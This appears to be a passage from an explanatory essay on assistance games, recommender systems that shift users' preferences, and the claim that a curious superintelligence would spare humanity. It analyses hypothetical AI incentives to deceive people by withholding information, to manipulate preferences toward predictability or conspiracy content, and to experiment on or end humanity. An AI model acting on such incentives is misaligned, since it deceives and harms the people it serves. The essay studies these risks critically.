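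For the same reason, a reward-learning system can't easily tell which questions matter. Shah imagines a household robot that asks Alice when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and finally where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Each answer reveals something about her preferences, but a robot that considers its future actions together with what it needs to learn can postpone the question about Mars until an invasion looks likely.

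The robot can also learn without asking. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl at once, whereas a reward-learning system would have to watch her bake one pie before helping with the next. Shah notes that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game split into a communication phase and an action phase. An ideal assistant without this restriction can do at least as well. Shah stresses that the paper is about ideal agents, not about how to build one.

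A robot can get some evidence about people's preferences before any interaction. In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah argues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still standing on a table, somebody probably wants it unbroken. But a robot that optimised only this inferred preference would have a "status quo bias" and strongly favour leaving things as they are. If Ruth's shelf is full of folk records, her assistant might conclude that the shelf should stay that way. And if the assistant chose most of the records, the shelf would partly reflect its own earlier decisions.

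*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) tested an assistant that learns a person's preferences while helping her. It suggests actions, and she decides whether to take them. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, it earned more reward for the person than systems that first learned the reward and then took over the decisions. A version that could also act for her did better still, but lost some of the safety of leaving each decision to her. De Peuter and Kaski point out that a system that acts alone under uncertainty has to be more cautious, because nobody will reject its mistakes.

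### Information gain as a rule for choosing questions

A system can use information gain without being trained to maximise it. In *active preference learning*, the developer can ask only a limited number of questions and uses information gain to choose them. The system then acts on the preference it has learned, without using information gain further.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* describes a method called DemPref. A person first demonstrates a task by guiding a robot arm through it, which gives the robot a rough estimate of what she wants. The robot then refines that estimate by asking her to compare pairs of movements. The paper proves that collecting demonstrations before asking questions maximises the information gained. It also adds a stopping rule, so that the robot stops asking when the burden of another question outweighs its expected benefit.

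In two user studies with a physical robot arm, people preferred this approach, and the robot learned their preferences more efficiently than with the alternatives. These results are from 2020 and rest on the assumption that the researchers already know which features of a movement matter to people. They provide little evidence about a chatbot's long-term effects on its users.

This use of information gain does not reward putting pressure on Ruth's preferences. The selection rule scores each question only by the information gained from its own answer, so a question would not score higher for unsettling Ruth in a way that made her later answers more informative.

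Information gain is still not the value of information. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) estimate a question's value by information gain and by disagreement. Disagreement is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that expect the person to prefer the first of two recorded clips. If six models in ten expect this, the disagreement is 0.24, whether the choice concerns something important or a detail that no decision depends on. In their experiments, choosing questions by disagreement within an ensemble worked better than the other methods they compared.

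Shin and colleagues also found a more basic problem with many existing benchmarks for systems that learn from recorded data. When they replaced every reward with zero or another constant, the trained systems often did about as well as with the true rewards, or better. In such tasks, an answer about the person's preferences has almost no value, however many bits it provides, so they selected and built other tasks in which the reward mattered.

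### When the assistant is wrong about the person

An assistant calculates the value of an answer from its own belief, so it may not ask when it most needs to. Suppose it is 95% sure that each of a thousand listeners wants jazz, but only 700 of them do. The average reward would be 0.70 for playing jazz without asking and 0.90 for asking. The assistant expects 0.95 from playing jazz, so it doesn't ask. An information-gain reward would do better, because the assistant would expect to gain 0.29 bits from each question and would therefore ask. If the prior gives the truth a probability of zero, neither objective can help, because no evidence can raise that probability.

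The assistant also needs a good model of how preferences lead to choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational their robot expected the person to be. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from what she did. If it expected perfect behaviour, it couldn't tell apart the many preferences that implied the same path. It did best when it expected her to be mostly rational.

A person may not yet know what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated an assistant helping people who were still learning how rewarding each of several options was. The assistant improved most people's results when it had an accurate model of how they learned, but their results could be worse than with no assistance if it assumed that they already knew the best option and only made occasional mistakes. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, by one of the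 paper's authors, explains that researchers often observe people while they are still finding out what they want. For example, Ruth might skip the first choral mass she hears because it is unfamiliar. An assistant that took this as a settled dislike would never offer her another, so she would not find out whether she liked choral music.

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant addresses part of this problem by learning a person's biases along with their preferences. This can be useful, since people do reject good advice. But when Ruth turns down a suggestion, she may dislike it or be making a mistake by her own standards. If the assistant attributes too many refusals to mistakes, it will discount evidence that it has misjudged her preferences.

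This matters more when the assistant controls what Ruth can see. In the 2016 game both players see everything, but real people don't. Shallow Review's research catalogue *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists a paper by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues on "observation interference" in games where the players see only part of the world. Some interference is harmless, such as when an assistant shows Ruth three recordings instead of three hundred to make her choice easier.

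Other interference is harder to defend. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that Ruth would enjoy a jazz club but predicts that she will stay at home if she hears how crowded it is. The reward is 1 if she goes and enjoys it, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore 0 if the assistant tells her about the crowd and 0.95 if it keeps quiet. If the assistant is wrong, keeping quiet also prevents Ruth from raising the objection that would have shown its mistake.

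This example limits the claim in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that assistance games remove incentives for deception. They do remove the incentive to make a bad recommendation look good, because the reward depends on what the person really wants, not on whether she approves of the result. But an assistant that is mistaken about her, or thinks she will misjudge what is good for her, may still expect to do better by misleading her.

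*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids estimating the person's preference, because even a slightly wrong estimate of the reward can lead to harmful behaviour. Its assistant tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, or her ability to influence what happens next. An assistant with this objective gains nothing directly from changing what Ruth wants. But she does not always want more options, and the assistant might offer her fifty genres on a morning when she would prefer silence.

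### Solving larger games

Most of the theory concerns ideal assistants, and even fairly small games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the problem easier by proving that the best policies need only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, not the whole history. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning with such beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while it is helping someone. It gives an exact solution for a class of problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step, as Ruth's assistant does when it asks about jazz.

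Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues studied a much larger game, in which an assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Most earlier experiments involved goals like collecting lemons and had about ten possible preferences or fewer, while this game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Even if every yes/no question halved the possibilities, finding the right one could take more than 1,300 questions, so the assistant has to learn from what the player builds and corrects. Laidlaw and colleagues say the two main difficulties in games of this size are modelling how people behave and choosing good actions while the goal is uncertain. Progress on these makes assistance games more practical, but the player already has a house in mind, so the experiment doesn't test whether an assistant would change what people want.

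*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which the person's preference may differ from round to round. It gives efficient algorithms for both the person and the assistant. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee applies only if the person also follows the prescribed algorithm, which Ruth is unlikely to do when choosing her morning music.

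### When the assistant can change the preference

Learning preferences only to make better decisions is safest when the preference is fixed. The assistant can then raise its reward by learning about Ruth or by acting on what it knows. If it can influence the preference θ, it can also raise its reward by changing what counts as success.

Suppose Ruth wants jazz on 60% of mornings and folk on the rest, with no pattern, and the assistant's reward depends on what she wants that day. If it asks every morning, its average reward is 0.90. It could instead play jazz for ten mornings without asking, averaging 0.60. After that, she wants jazz on 95% of mornings, so the assistant can play jazz every day without asking and average 0.95.

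| Length of service | Ask every morning | Change her taste, then stop asking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mornings | 27 | 25 |
| 70 mornings | 63 | 63 |
| 100 mornings | 90 | 91.5 |

After seventy mornings, the assistant has more total reward if it has changed her preferences than if it hasn't. It gets no reward for predicting her, but it loses less reward to asking questions when she becomes more predictable. This pressure to make her predictable is the opposite of the pressure from a gross information-gain reward, and close to the pressure from an accuracy objective. In this example, the pressure would disappear if asking didn't reduce the reward, because the assistant could then earn 1 every morning by asking.

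Carroll and colleagues study this problem in general with a model in which the machine's actions affect both the world and the person's preferences. In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Suppose its reward comes from Bob's preferences at each moment. Bob initially hates such content, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. The total is zero after two steps and 100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, the system therefore gets the most reward by continuing to show him conspiracy theories.

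Judging everything by the person's initial preferences, as with Charlie's therapy chatbot, protects Bob only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in".

We also can't always decide the matter by asking which version of a person would approve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet. His present self would want encouragement that his future self would wish he had never received.

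The mathematics alone can't settle such cases. Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. For example, the first experience could be a painful session of physiotherapy, and the patient could later become glad of each one. Adding the person's preferences to the state of the world lets the machine keep track of them, but somebody still has to decide which preferences should count. Similarly, with a penalty on preference shift, somebody would have to decide which shifts to penalise.

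Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve when they can change. Some allow influence that people would probably object to, while others are so restrictive that in many situations the best policy is to do nothing. This is strong evidence that learning preferences only as a means is not enough to make a system safe, but it does not show that acceptable assistance is impossible. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

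## What recommender systems do to the variety of people's choices

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argues that recommender systems change people's preferences "so that they become more predictable", because this can get more clicks than showing people what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

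A feed might get more clicks if a person's tastes narrow. Suppose Ruth clicks only on posts about the genre she is in the mood for, which is equally likely to be jazz or folk. If the feed can't tell which, half its posts get a click on average. If she always wanted jazz, every post could get one.

Someone then publicly asked for evidence, accepting that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubting that current systems did. Changing people is hard, so the gain from making them more predictable might be too small to distinguish from noise, or much smaller than the gain from matching posts to their existing tastes. Telling people what is available is also different from changing what they want. If a feed introduces Ruth to a folk music channel, she may click on its next ten videos because she has always liked that kind of folk. Someone replied that Facebook had experimented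 with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. This method can credit an action with its later effects, which is one of the conditions for pressure, but the experiment is not evidence that the notifications changed anyone's preferences.

### Four measurements

Studies of recommender systems measure several different things, and a result about one of them may say little about the others:

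- *Similarity between users* is how much different people's choices overlap. Homogenisation is an increase in this overlap.
- *Variety within one user* is how widely a single person's choices range.
- *Predictability of one user* is how accurately a system can forecast that person's next choice.
- *Preference change* is a change in what the person would choose if the options and her information about them stayed the same.

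In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) imagine four users who each consume a different item until a recommender leads them all to consume the same two. In a music version, each listener starts with a single genre: jazz, folk, opera or blues. After the recommender's influence, each picks between jazz and folk at random. The overlap in the table is the *Jaccard index*, the number of genres both listeners play divided by the number that at least one of them plays.

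| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between any two listeners | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy of one listener's genres | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Best forecast using the listener's own history | 100% correct | 50% correct |
| Best forecast using only the service's totals | 25% correct | 50% correct |

Each listener now chooses a wider variety of music, but different listeners' choices have become more alike. Listeners' choices are also harder to predict from their own histories, although a newcomer's choices are easier to predict from everyone else's. Their preferences may not have changed, because the service may just have put jazz and folk at the top of every screen.

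An identity explains how variety can rise for each person and fall overall:

entropy of all plays = average entropy within a listener + information that knowing the listener gives about the genre.

Before the change, the total of 2 bits comes entirely from differences between listeners. Afterwards the total is 1 bit, and all of it comes from variety within each listener.

### Homogenisation when preferences stay fixed

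People's choices can become more alike even if nobody's preferences change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. In each of 100 rounds, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item she had not yet consumed. Users had a good idea of what they would like, but they favoured items near the top of a ranked list. Each user multiplied the value she expected from an item by n^(−0.8), where n was its place on the list. An item in second place had to seem 74% better than the top item to be picked over it, and an item in tenth place had to seem more than six times as good.

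Four of the recommenders in the simulation imitated common designs. One used overall popularity, one the attributes of items, one the choices of a user's friends, and one *matrix factorisation*, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts choices from how well a user's list matches an item's. For comparison, Chaney and colleagues also included random recommendations and "ideal" ones based on each user's true preferences.

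The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers compared each pair's overlap with what it would have been under ideal recommendations. When they trained the recommenders only once, the extra overlap was small and later disappeared. When they retrained them every round, every design except the random one made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations did. The extra overlap kept growing with further retraining, without a matching gain in how much users valued what they consumed.

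A feedback loop causes this homogenisation. Suppose Ruth plays a jazz recording partly because it is at the top of her list. The next version of the recommender treats this as evidence of her taste and recommends the recording to people who resemble her. Some of them play it for the same reason, which adds to the apparent evidence. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the training data to correct for such distortions could both reduce homogenisation and increase the value to users.

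This loop creates no pressure, because training gave the recommenders no credit for altering later choices.

The losses may also be unequal. With every recommender, users who got less value than ideal recommendations would have given them tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like their neighbours'. People with unusual tastes might fare worst, because a short list of numbers describes those tastes badly.

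*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt this simulation from its published description, without the original code, and ran 400 trials for each recommender and training method, compared with ten in the original. The results did not match exactly, but homogenisation was again much greater with repeated training, and random recommendations again had about the same effect as ideal ones. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be due to a programming error or to chance in a small number of runs. But both simulations make the same assumptions about how people choose, so the second adds no evidence that those assumptions hold for real people.

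### Narrowing without a recommender

A person's choices can also narrow without any recommendations. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) models people who don't know how much they will like an item until they try it. When they try one, they also learn about similar items.

In one of their examples, four items are arranged in a circle. Suppose they are recordings, and Ruth initially expects a value of 0 from each, with a variance of 1. She plays one and finds it is worth 0.5 to her. Her expectation rises to 0.25 for the two recordings next to it but only to 0.125 for the one opposite, so she plays one of the adjacent recordings next. If she likes that too, she stays in the same part of the circle.

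Risk aversion strengthens this effect. After the first recording, the variance of Ruth's belief is 0.75 for the neighbours and 0.94 for the opposite recording. Suppose the first recording had disappointed her, with a value of −0.5, and she subtracts the variance from the expected value of each recording she hasn't tried. The neighbours then score −1.00 and the opposite recording −1.06, so she still chooses a neighbour of the recording she didn't like.

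Aridor and colleagues designed the model to explain an earlier finding by Nguyen and colleagues that film viewers watched an increasingly narrow range of films even when they were not following recommendations. In the model, a recommender gives each user information about the part of an item's value that is the same for everyone. This leads users to choose items outside their usual range, but often the same items as other users, so each person's choices become more varied while different people's choices become more alike.

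The model shows why before-and-after comparisons can mislead. If Ruth's listening narrows during her first year with a music service, the recommender might have caused it, or it might have slowed a narrowing that would have happened anyway. To tell which, we need to compare listeners who use the recommender with similar listeners who don't.

### Separating variety between people from variety within them

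*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) uses a simulation that places items and people's preferences on a single scale of genres. Variety *between* users is the variance, across users, of the average genre each one consumes. Variety *within* users is the variance in genre of what each person consumes, averaged over users. If everyone consumes the same number of items, the two add up to the variance of everything consumed.

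Anwar and colleagues define the strength of the filter-bubble effect as the variety between users' choices divided by the variety within each user's choices. Suppose these start at 4 and 2, giving a ratio of 2. If a recommender cuts the variety between users to 1 and leaves the variety within users unchanged, the ratio falls to 0.5. That would count as a much weaker filter bubble, even though users' individual choices had not become any broader on average.

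Something close to this happened in the simulation, which had 1,000 users and ran for 100 rounds. Recommendations based on past consumption greatly reduced the variety between users and barely changed the average variety within them. Most users had tastes near the middle of the scale, so items there gained an early lead and the recommenders kept promoting them. The change within users depended on their tastes. Users with unusual tastes consumed a wider range than they did without recommendations, because the recommender drew them towards the popular middle. Users already near the middle consumed a narrower range.

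The kind of information a recommender provided also mattered. When it showed users the true genre of each item, they stayed closer to their own tastes, so choices varied more between users and less within each user's own selection. Showing them the true quality had the opposite effect, because they then chose good items further from their tastes. A recommender can therefore make people's choices more or less alike by changing what information it shows, without changing their preferences.

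### More accurate recommenders do not always homogenise more

If homogenisation were a by-product of accurate prediction, the most accurate recommenders should cause the most of it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on this. The study used the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories to simulate another 24 months of shopping, retraining the recommenders as new purchases came in. For each purchase, a customer followed the recommender with a fixed probability, set between zero and one in different simulations, and otherwise chose independently.

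The table shows each personalised recommender's accuracy on real purchases before the simulation, from 0 to 1. It also shows how the overlap between customers changed as they followed the recommender more often.

| Recommender | Accuracy | Similarity between customers |
|---|---|---|
| NeuMF | 0.281 | Fell by up to 33% |
| BPR | 0.237 | Rose moderately |
| SpectralCF | 0.227 | Rose moderately |
| LightGCN | 0.197 | Rose by up to 110% |
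| MultiVAE | 0.173 | Rose sharply |
| Item-KNN | 0.154 | Fell slightly |

The most and least accurate recommenders both made customers less alike. LightGCN, which spreads information through a network of customers and products, eventually recommended only the 20 most popular categories when customers always followed it. Recommendations from NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network, stayed more personal. These results suggest that how alike customers become depends more on how a recommender handles popularity than on its accuracy.

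All the recommenders appeared to increase the variety within each customer's purchases, but this result depends on the measure. Barlacchi and colleagues used the *Gini coefficient*, which is zero when purchases are spread equally across categories and approaches one when a few categories account for nearly all of them. They calculated it only over the categories each customer had bought from, so the purchases of someone who bought equally from two categories would count as more varied than those of someone who bought unevenly from twenty. They say the increase mainly reflected repeated purchases of a few popular items.

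The probability that customers follow a recommendation was also an assumption, so the simulation can show what would happen if they followed LightGCN 80% of the time, but not whether they would.

### A trial with Spotify podcasts

Randomised field experiments avoid some of these assumptions because real people make the choices. Holtz and colleagues studied a trial that Spotify ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries. None had streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify before, and all saw a row of ten podcasts labelled "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a neural network used each person's music history and demographic details to select the podcasts. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

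Both versions aimed only to increase podcast listening. The personalised version increased streams per user by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the average entropy of the categories they heard was 11.5% lower with personalisation, but variety across the whole group was 6.0% higher. Personalisation was therefore associated with narrower listening for each person and bigger differences between people, the opposite of homogenisation.

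The result for individuals is weaker evidence than the other two. Spotify assigned people to the groups at random, but personalisation also affected who became a podcast listener. Suppose 100 people in each group would have listened anyway, with an average entropy of 0.7 bits. If personalisation brings in another 20 who each try a single category, the average falls to 0.58 bits, a drop of 17%, although nobody's listening has narrowed. Holtz and colleagues say their figure is not a causal effect on individuals. When they included people who streamed nothing, whose entropy counts as zero, personalisation increased average entropy.

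They also estimated that the increase in listening came entirely from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. People who would have listened either way streamed about 0.08 fewer podcasts each with personalisation.

The trial also seems to have affected listening that began elsewhere in the app. People's tastes may have changed, or they may just have searched for a podcast they had discovered in the recommended row. Spotify did not update the recommendations during the two weeks, and it hid the row once a person had streamed or followed a podcast. The trial is therefore good evidence of how people respond when they are first recommended certain podcasts, but it could not show the effects of repeatedly retraining the recommender.

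### A trial with an online retailer

A larger trial, reported in Lee and Hosanagar's *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017), found a different pattern. It used two weeks of data from August 2013 on 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of a large retailer. About 80% saw no recommendations. The rest saw either products that people with similar viewing histories had viewed or products that people with similar purchase histories had bought. The retailer retrained both recommenders every three days.

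| Group | Visitors who bought something | Purchases per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 1.46% | 2.44 |
| Based on views | 1.52% | 2.46 |
| Based on purchases | 1.47% | 2.56 |

Both recommenders concentrated views and purchases on fewer kinds of product, and the one based on purchases had the stronger effect. The variety within each person's purchases seemed to increase slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Barlacchi and colleagues cite the trial as showing that recommendations increase individual variety, which is a stronger claim than this pooled result supports. Most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks, so the trial had little chance of detecting a change in individual variety.

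Lee and Hosanagar also found that people explored new products, but similar people explored the same ones. Niche products gained sales, though popular products gained more. For example, if a popular kettle goes from 100 sales to 130 and an obscure one goes from 10 to 11, the obscure kettle's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 7.8%.

Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted this combination in their 2009 paper *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. Many recommenders rely on past sales, so they have trouble recommending a product that few people have bought. Popular products then get more recommendations, which makes them more popular. A shop could cause this without trying to make its customers predictable or tracking whether their preferences changed.

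The Spotify and retail trials do not necessarily contradict each other. The retailer compared showing recommendations with showing none, whereas Spotify compared personalised recommendations with popular ones. A list of the most popular podcasts already encourages people to make the same choices, so replacing it with a personalised list could easily make their choices less alike.

### Other evidence from real services

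Holtz and colleagues describe another field experiment, by Claussen and colleagues, in which personalisation reduced the variety of what each person consumed, even on parts of the website that were not personalised. That spillover is closer to what a lasting change in people would produce, although habits or knowledge picked up in the personalised part could also explain it.

In an observational study of Spotify, Anderson and colleagues found that people's own selections were more varied than what they heard through recommendations. People whose listening became more varied over time also came to rely less on recommendations. Without random assignment, we can't tell whether recommendations narrowed people's listening or whether people looked for music themselves when they wanted variety.

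In the same study, people who listened to a wider range of music were less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety causes loyalty, training a recommender to keep subscribers for years could lead it to broaden their listening. This would weaken Russell's argument in one respect, because a system that took its long-term effects into account might do better with less predictable users.

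Evidence on political content is also mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite one large study that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes and another that found exposure to extreme content increased along chains of recommendations. These results could both be right, since the first concerns attitudes and the second exposure. Lucherini and colleagues note that quantitative studies have found little evidence of filter bubbles, unlike studies that use other approaches such as ethnography. They suggest several possible reasons, including differences between platforms and effects that appear only over time.

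### Live tests of exploration

Some companies also reward recommenders for showing people something new. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of doing this on a Google platform with billions of users.

One method adds a bonus to the training objective for the entropy of the recommender's own selections, which encourages the system to recommend a wider range of items. Unlike a surprise reward, this bonus does not directly reward erratic behaviour from the user.

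The second method gives extra reward for discovering a new interest. An item counts as surprising if its topic differs from the topics of everything the user has interacted with before. If the user responds well to it, the program multiplies the usual reward by a constant greater than one. Chen and colleagues preferred this to adding a fixed bonus, which would also reward surprising items that the user ignored. The next table compares the two approaches for Ruth, using made-up rewards.

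| Recording | Usual reward | Doubled if new and enjoyed | Bonus of 3 if new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar jazz, which she plays | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Her first choral mass, which she plays | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Her first choral mass, which she skips | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Doubling the reward for new music still favours it more than Ruth's choices alone would justify. If she plays familiar jazz 90% of the time the recommender offers it, the average reward is 3.6. The average for a new mass that she plays only half the time is 4, so the recommender offers her the mass.

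The third method adds a marker to the user's history whenever she enjoys something surprising, which helps the recommender act on the new interest.

Doubling the reward creates a different pressure from a pure novelty reward. A recommender gains nothing from keeping Ruth unsettled if she then skips what it offers, but it could gain by making her more willing to enjoy unfamiliar topics. The supply of new topics is also limited, since choral music stops being new after the first mass she plays. Because the usual reward includes later responses, training can also credit a recommendation for starting a habit that keeps her listening for months.

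Chen and colleagues link *serendipity*, meaning recommendations that are both surprising and relevant, to a better long-term experience, which they measured by how many casual users became "core" users. This is evidence that some exploration can help a company keep its users, but it doesn't show what happened to those users' preferences. Somebody might use a service more because she has found music she loves or because she has formed a habit she would rather not have.

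*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su et al., 2023), a later Google study, explains that standard trials often find that exploration has no effect or a negative effect on engagement because they miss its long-term benefits. The study measures those benefits by how much exploration increases the range of content available to recommend. Suppose one version of a video service finds an audience for an unknown singer. Once her videos have a record of views, the other version can recommend them too, so comparing the two groups of users would miss part of the gain. Exploration of this kind mainly gathers information about videos, so it creates less incentive to change the people who watch them.

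*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines *exploration saturation* as the point at which more exploration stops helping a user and may begin to reduce engagement or relevance. It argues that this point differs between people, so recommending the same amount of novelty to everyone can affect them unequally. Ruth might enjoy one unfamiliar recording in five, while her neighbour finds one in twenty too many. An additive bonus would keep rewarding the recommender for novelty after both had reached saturation.

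### Testing Russell's claim

None of these trials tested whether a recommender made people more predictable because doing so raised its score. A direct test would compare two recommenders that differed only in whether training credited each recommendation with its effect on later clicks. The company running the test would assign users at random, run both versions long enough for people's habits to change, and include everyone it had assigned in the results, even those who stopped using the service.

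The experiment would also need a measure of predictability that doesn't depend on how much each recommender has learned about its users. Researchers could show both groups the same varied selection for a few weeks and train a fresh model on an equal amount of data from each. If the group whose recommender was trained with credit for later clicks was easier to predict, that would be evidence that the training had changed people's behaviour.

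Showing a change in preference would be harder, since Ruth might choose more jazz during those weeks just because she had learned the names of more jazz musicians. Comparing her choices among recordings that people in both groups already knew well would reduce this problem. Krueger and colleagues made a similar comparison of training methods in a news simulation, and Carroll and colleagues examined preference shifts directly in simulations in 2022, but neither study could show how readily real people's preferences change.

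Even if the result were clearly positive, we would still need to compare how much of the gain came from better matching with how much came from users becoming more predictable. Suppose the feed trained for later clicks gained 10% more of them, with 9 points from better matching and 1 from more predictable users. Russell would be right that the feed makes users more predictable, but the effect would be small, which would support the person who asked for evidence.

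## The argument that a curious machine would protect people

If people are worth studying, a machine rewarded for learning may have a reason to keep them alive. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber have both used this idea to argue that AI far more capable than people need not threaten them.

The argument is that a curious machine can go on learning from people if it leaves them alone, but if it destroys them, it permanently loses everything it had not yet learned. It would also give up little by sparing them. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's light, so a machine that could use the rest would gain hardly anything by taking Earth's share as well. The machine doesn't have to care about people, as long as it expects to learn more from them than from whatever else it could do with the resources they use.

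### Musk's version

Musk made this argument in July 2023, while introducing xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, also quotes Musk's reasons for not programming morality into an AI directly. Somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and Musk feared that an AI taught to be good could flip into its opposite.

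In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Musk derived the argument from xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe. He said an AI with that goal would be curious about where humanity will go and would therefore want humanity to continue. Patel asked why it wouldn't find robots more interesting. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free only enough resources to increase the number of robots slightly, that the robots would all be identical, and that the information humanity holds would be lost. In an October 2026 interview, he again described human civilisation as a valuable sample for a curious machine, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

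### Schmidhuber's version

Schmidhuber has a formal definition of what is interesting. In his theory, data interest a learner while it is getting better at compressing them, which means storing them in fewer bits:

interest = bits needed before the latest improvement − bits needed after it.

Suppose Ruth alternates between jazz and folk for a hundred mornings. A program that finds no pattern needs 1 bit for each morning, or 100 bits. If it discovers the alternation, it might need only 10 bits for the whole record, so the discovery has an interest of 90 bits. Her next hundred mornings are boring because there is nothing left to save. If she had tossed a coin each morning, the record would need 100 bits however long the program studied it, and its interest would be zero. An efficient code spends −log₂ P bits on an event of probability P, so interest is essentially the learning-progress reward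 applied to everything the learner has recorded.

A summary of one interview on VoiceRank reports that Schmidhuber expects AI scientists to be fascinated by their own origins and therefore motivated to protect life. His definition implies that this fascination will end, and he accepts this in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, where he says that AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it and will then find other AIs the most interesting sources of information. He doesn't conclude that they will be dangerous. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that people take little interest in ants and have not killed them all. But here the machine's indifference, not its curiosity, is supposed to keep people safe, and people do destroy an ants' nest when they want to build on the site.

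### Interest without welfare

Alexander objects that being interested in people is different from wanting them to do well. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies don't benefit. He imagines a machine that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group.

This objection holds for every kind of curiosity reward discussed so far. Suppose the machine can already predict how Ruth behaves when she is contented. It can't predict whether she would turn to jazz or to folk if it cut her off from her friends for a month, and assigns each a probability of one half. Isolating her would provide 1 bit of information, compared with none if the machine didn't interfere. Surprise and novelty rewards would favour the same experiment, because none of these rewards depends on how she feels.

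Musk told Patel that it would be much more interesting to see humanity grow and prosper than to eliminate it. Even if he is right, people could survive without prospering, and he gives no reason why a curious machine would find that less interesting than seeing them prosper.

### When the machine has learned enough

A curious machine could get bored of people once it had studied them. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they knew. This objection would be correct if people never changed, because there is a finite amount to learn about a fixed subject. But societies do change, and nobody knows what music or laws people will make in a century. Musk's argument that a curious machine would want to see where humanity will go relies on this uncertainty.

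If the supply of new information renews itself, the pressure to interfere returns. A machine rewarded for gross information gain could increase its reward by unsettling a society that had become peaceful and set in its ways. In the October interview, Musk speculated that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it will shut it down if it gets dull. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* quotes his advice as "just don't be boring". People who relied on a machine's curiosity for their survival would likewise have to keep it interested.

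Another objection concerns a machine whose objective favors having the answer over finding it out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, argues that "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Whether the machine would gain by ending humanity depends on its reward. Suppose it assigns equal probability to eight futures for humanity, and can either wait to see which one happens or end humanity now.

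| Reward | Wait and see | End humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained from observing the outcome | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Accuracy of the forecast (log-likelihood) | −3 bits | 0 bits |

A machine that has decided to end humanity already knows the outcome, so it gains no information by observing that outcome. Mowshowitz's objection therefore applies to an accuracy reward but not to a gross information-gain reward. Alexander gives a similar example of an AI that values knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, and empties the solar system to be certain.

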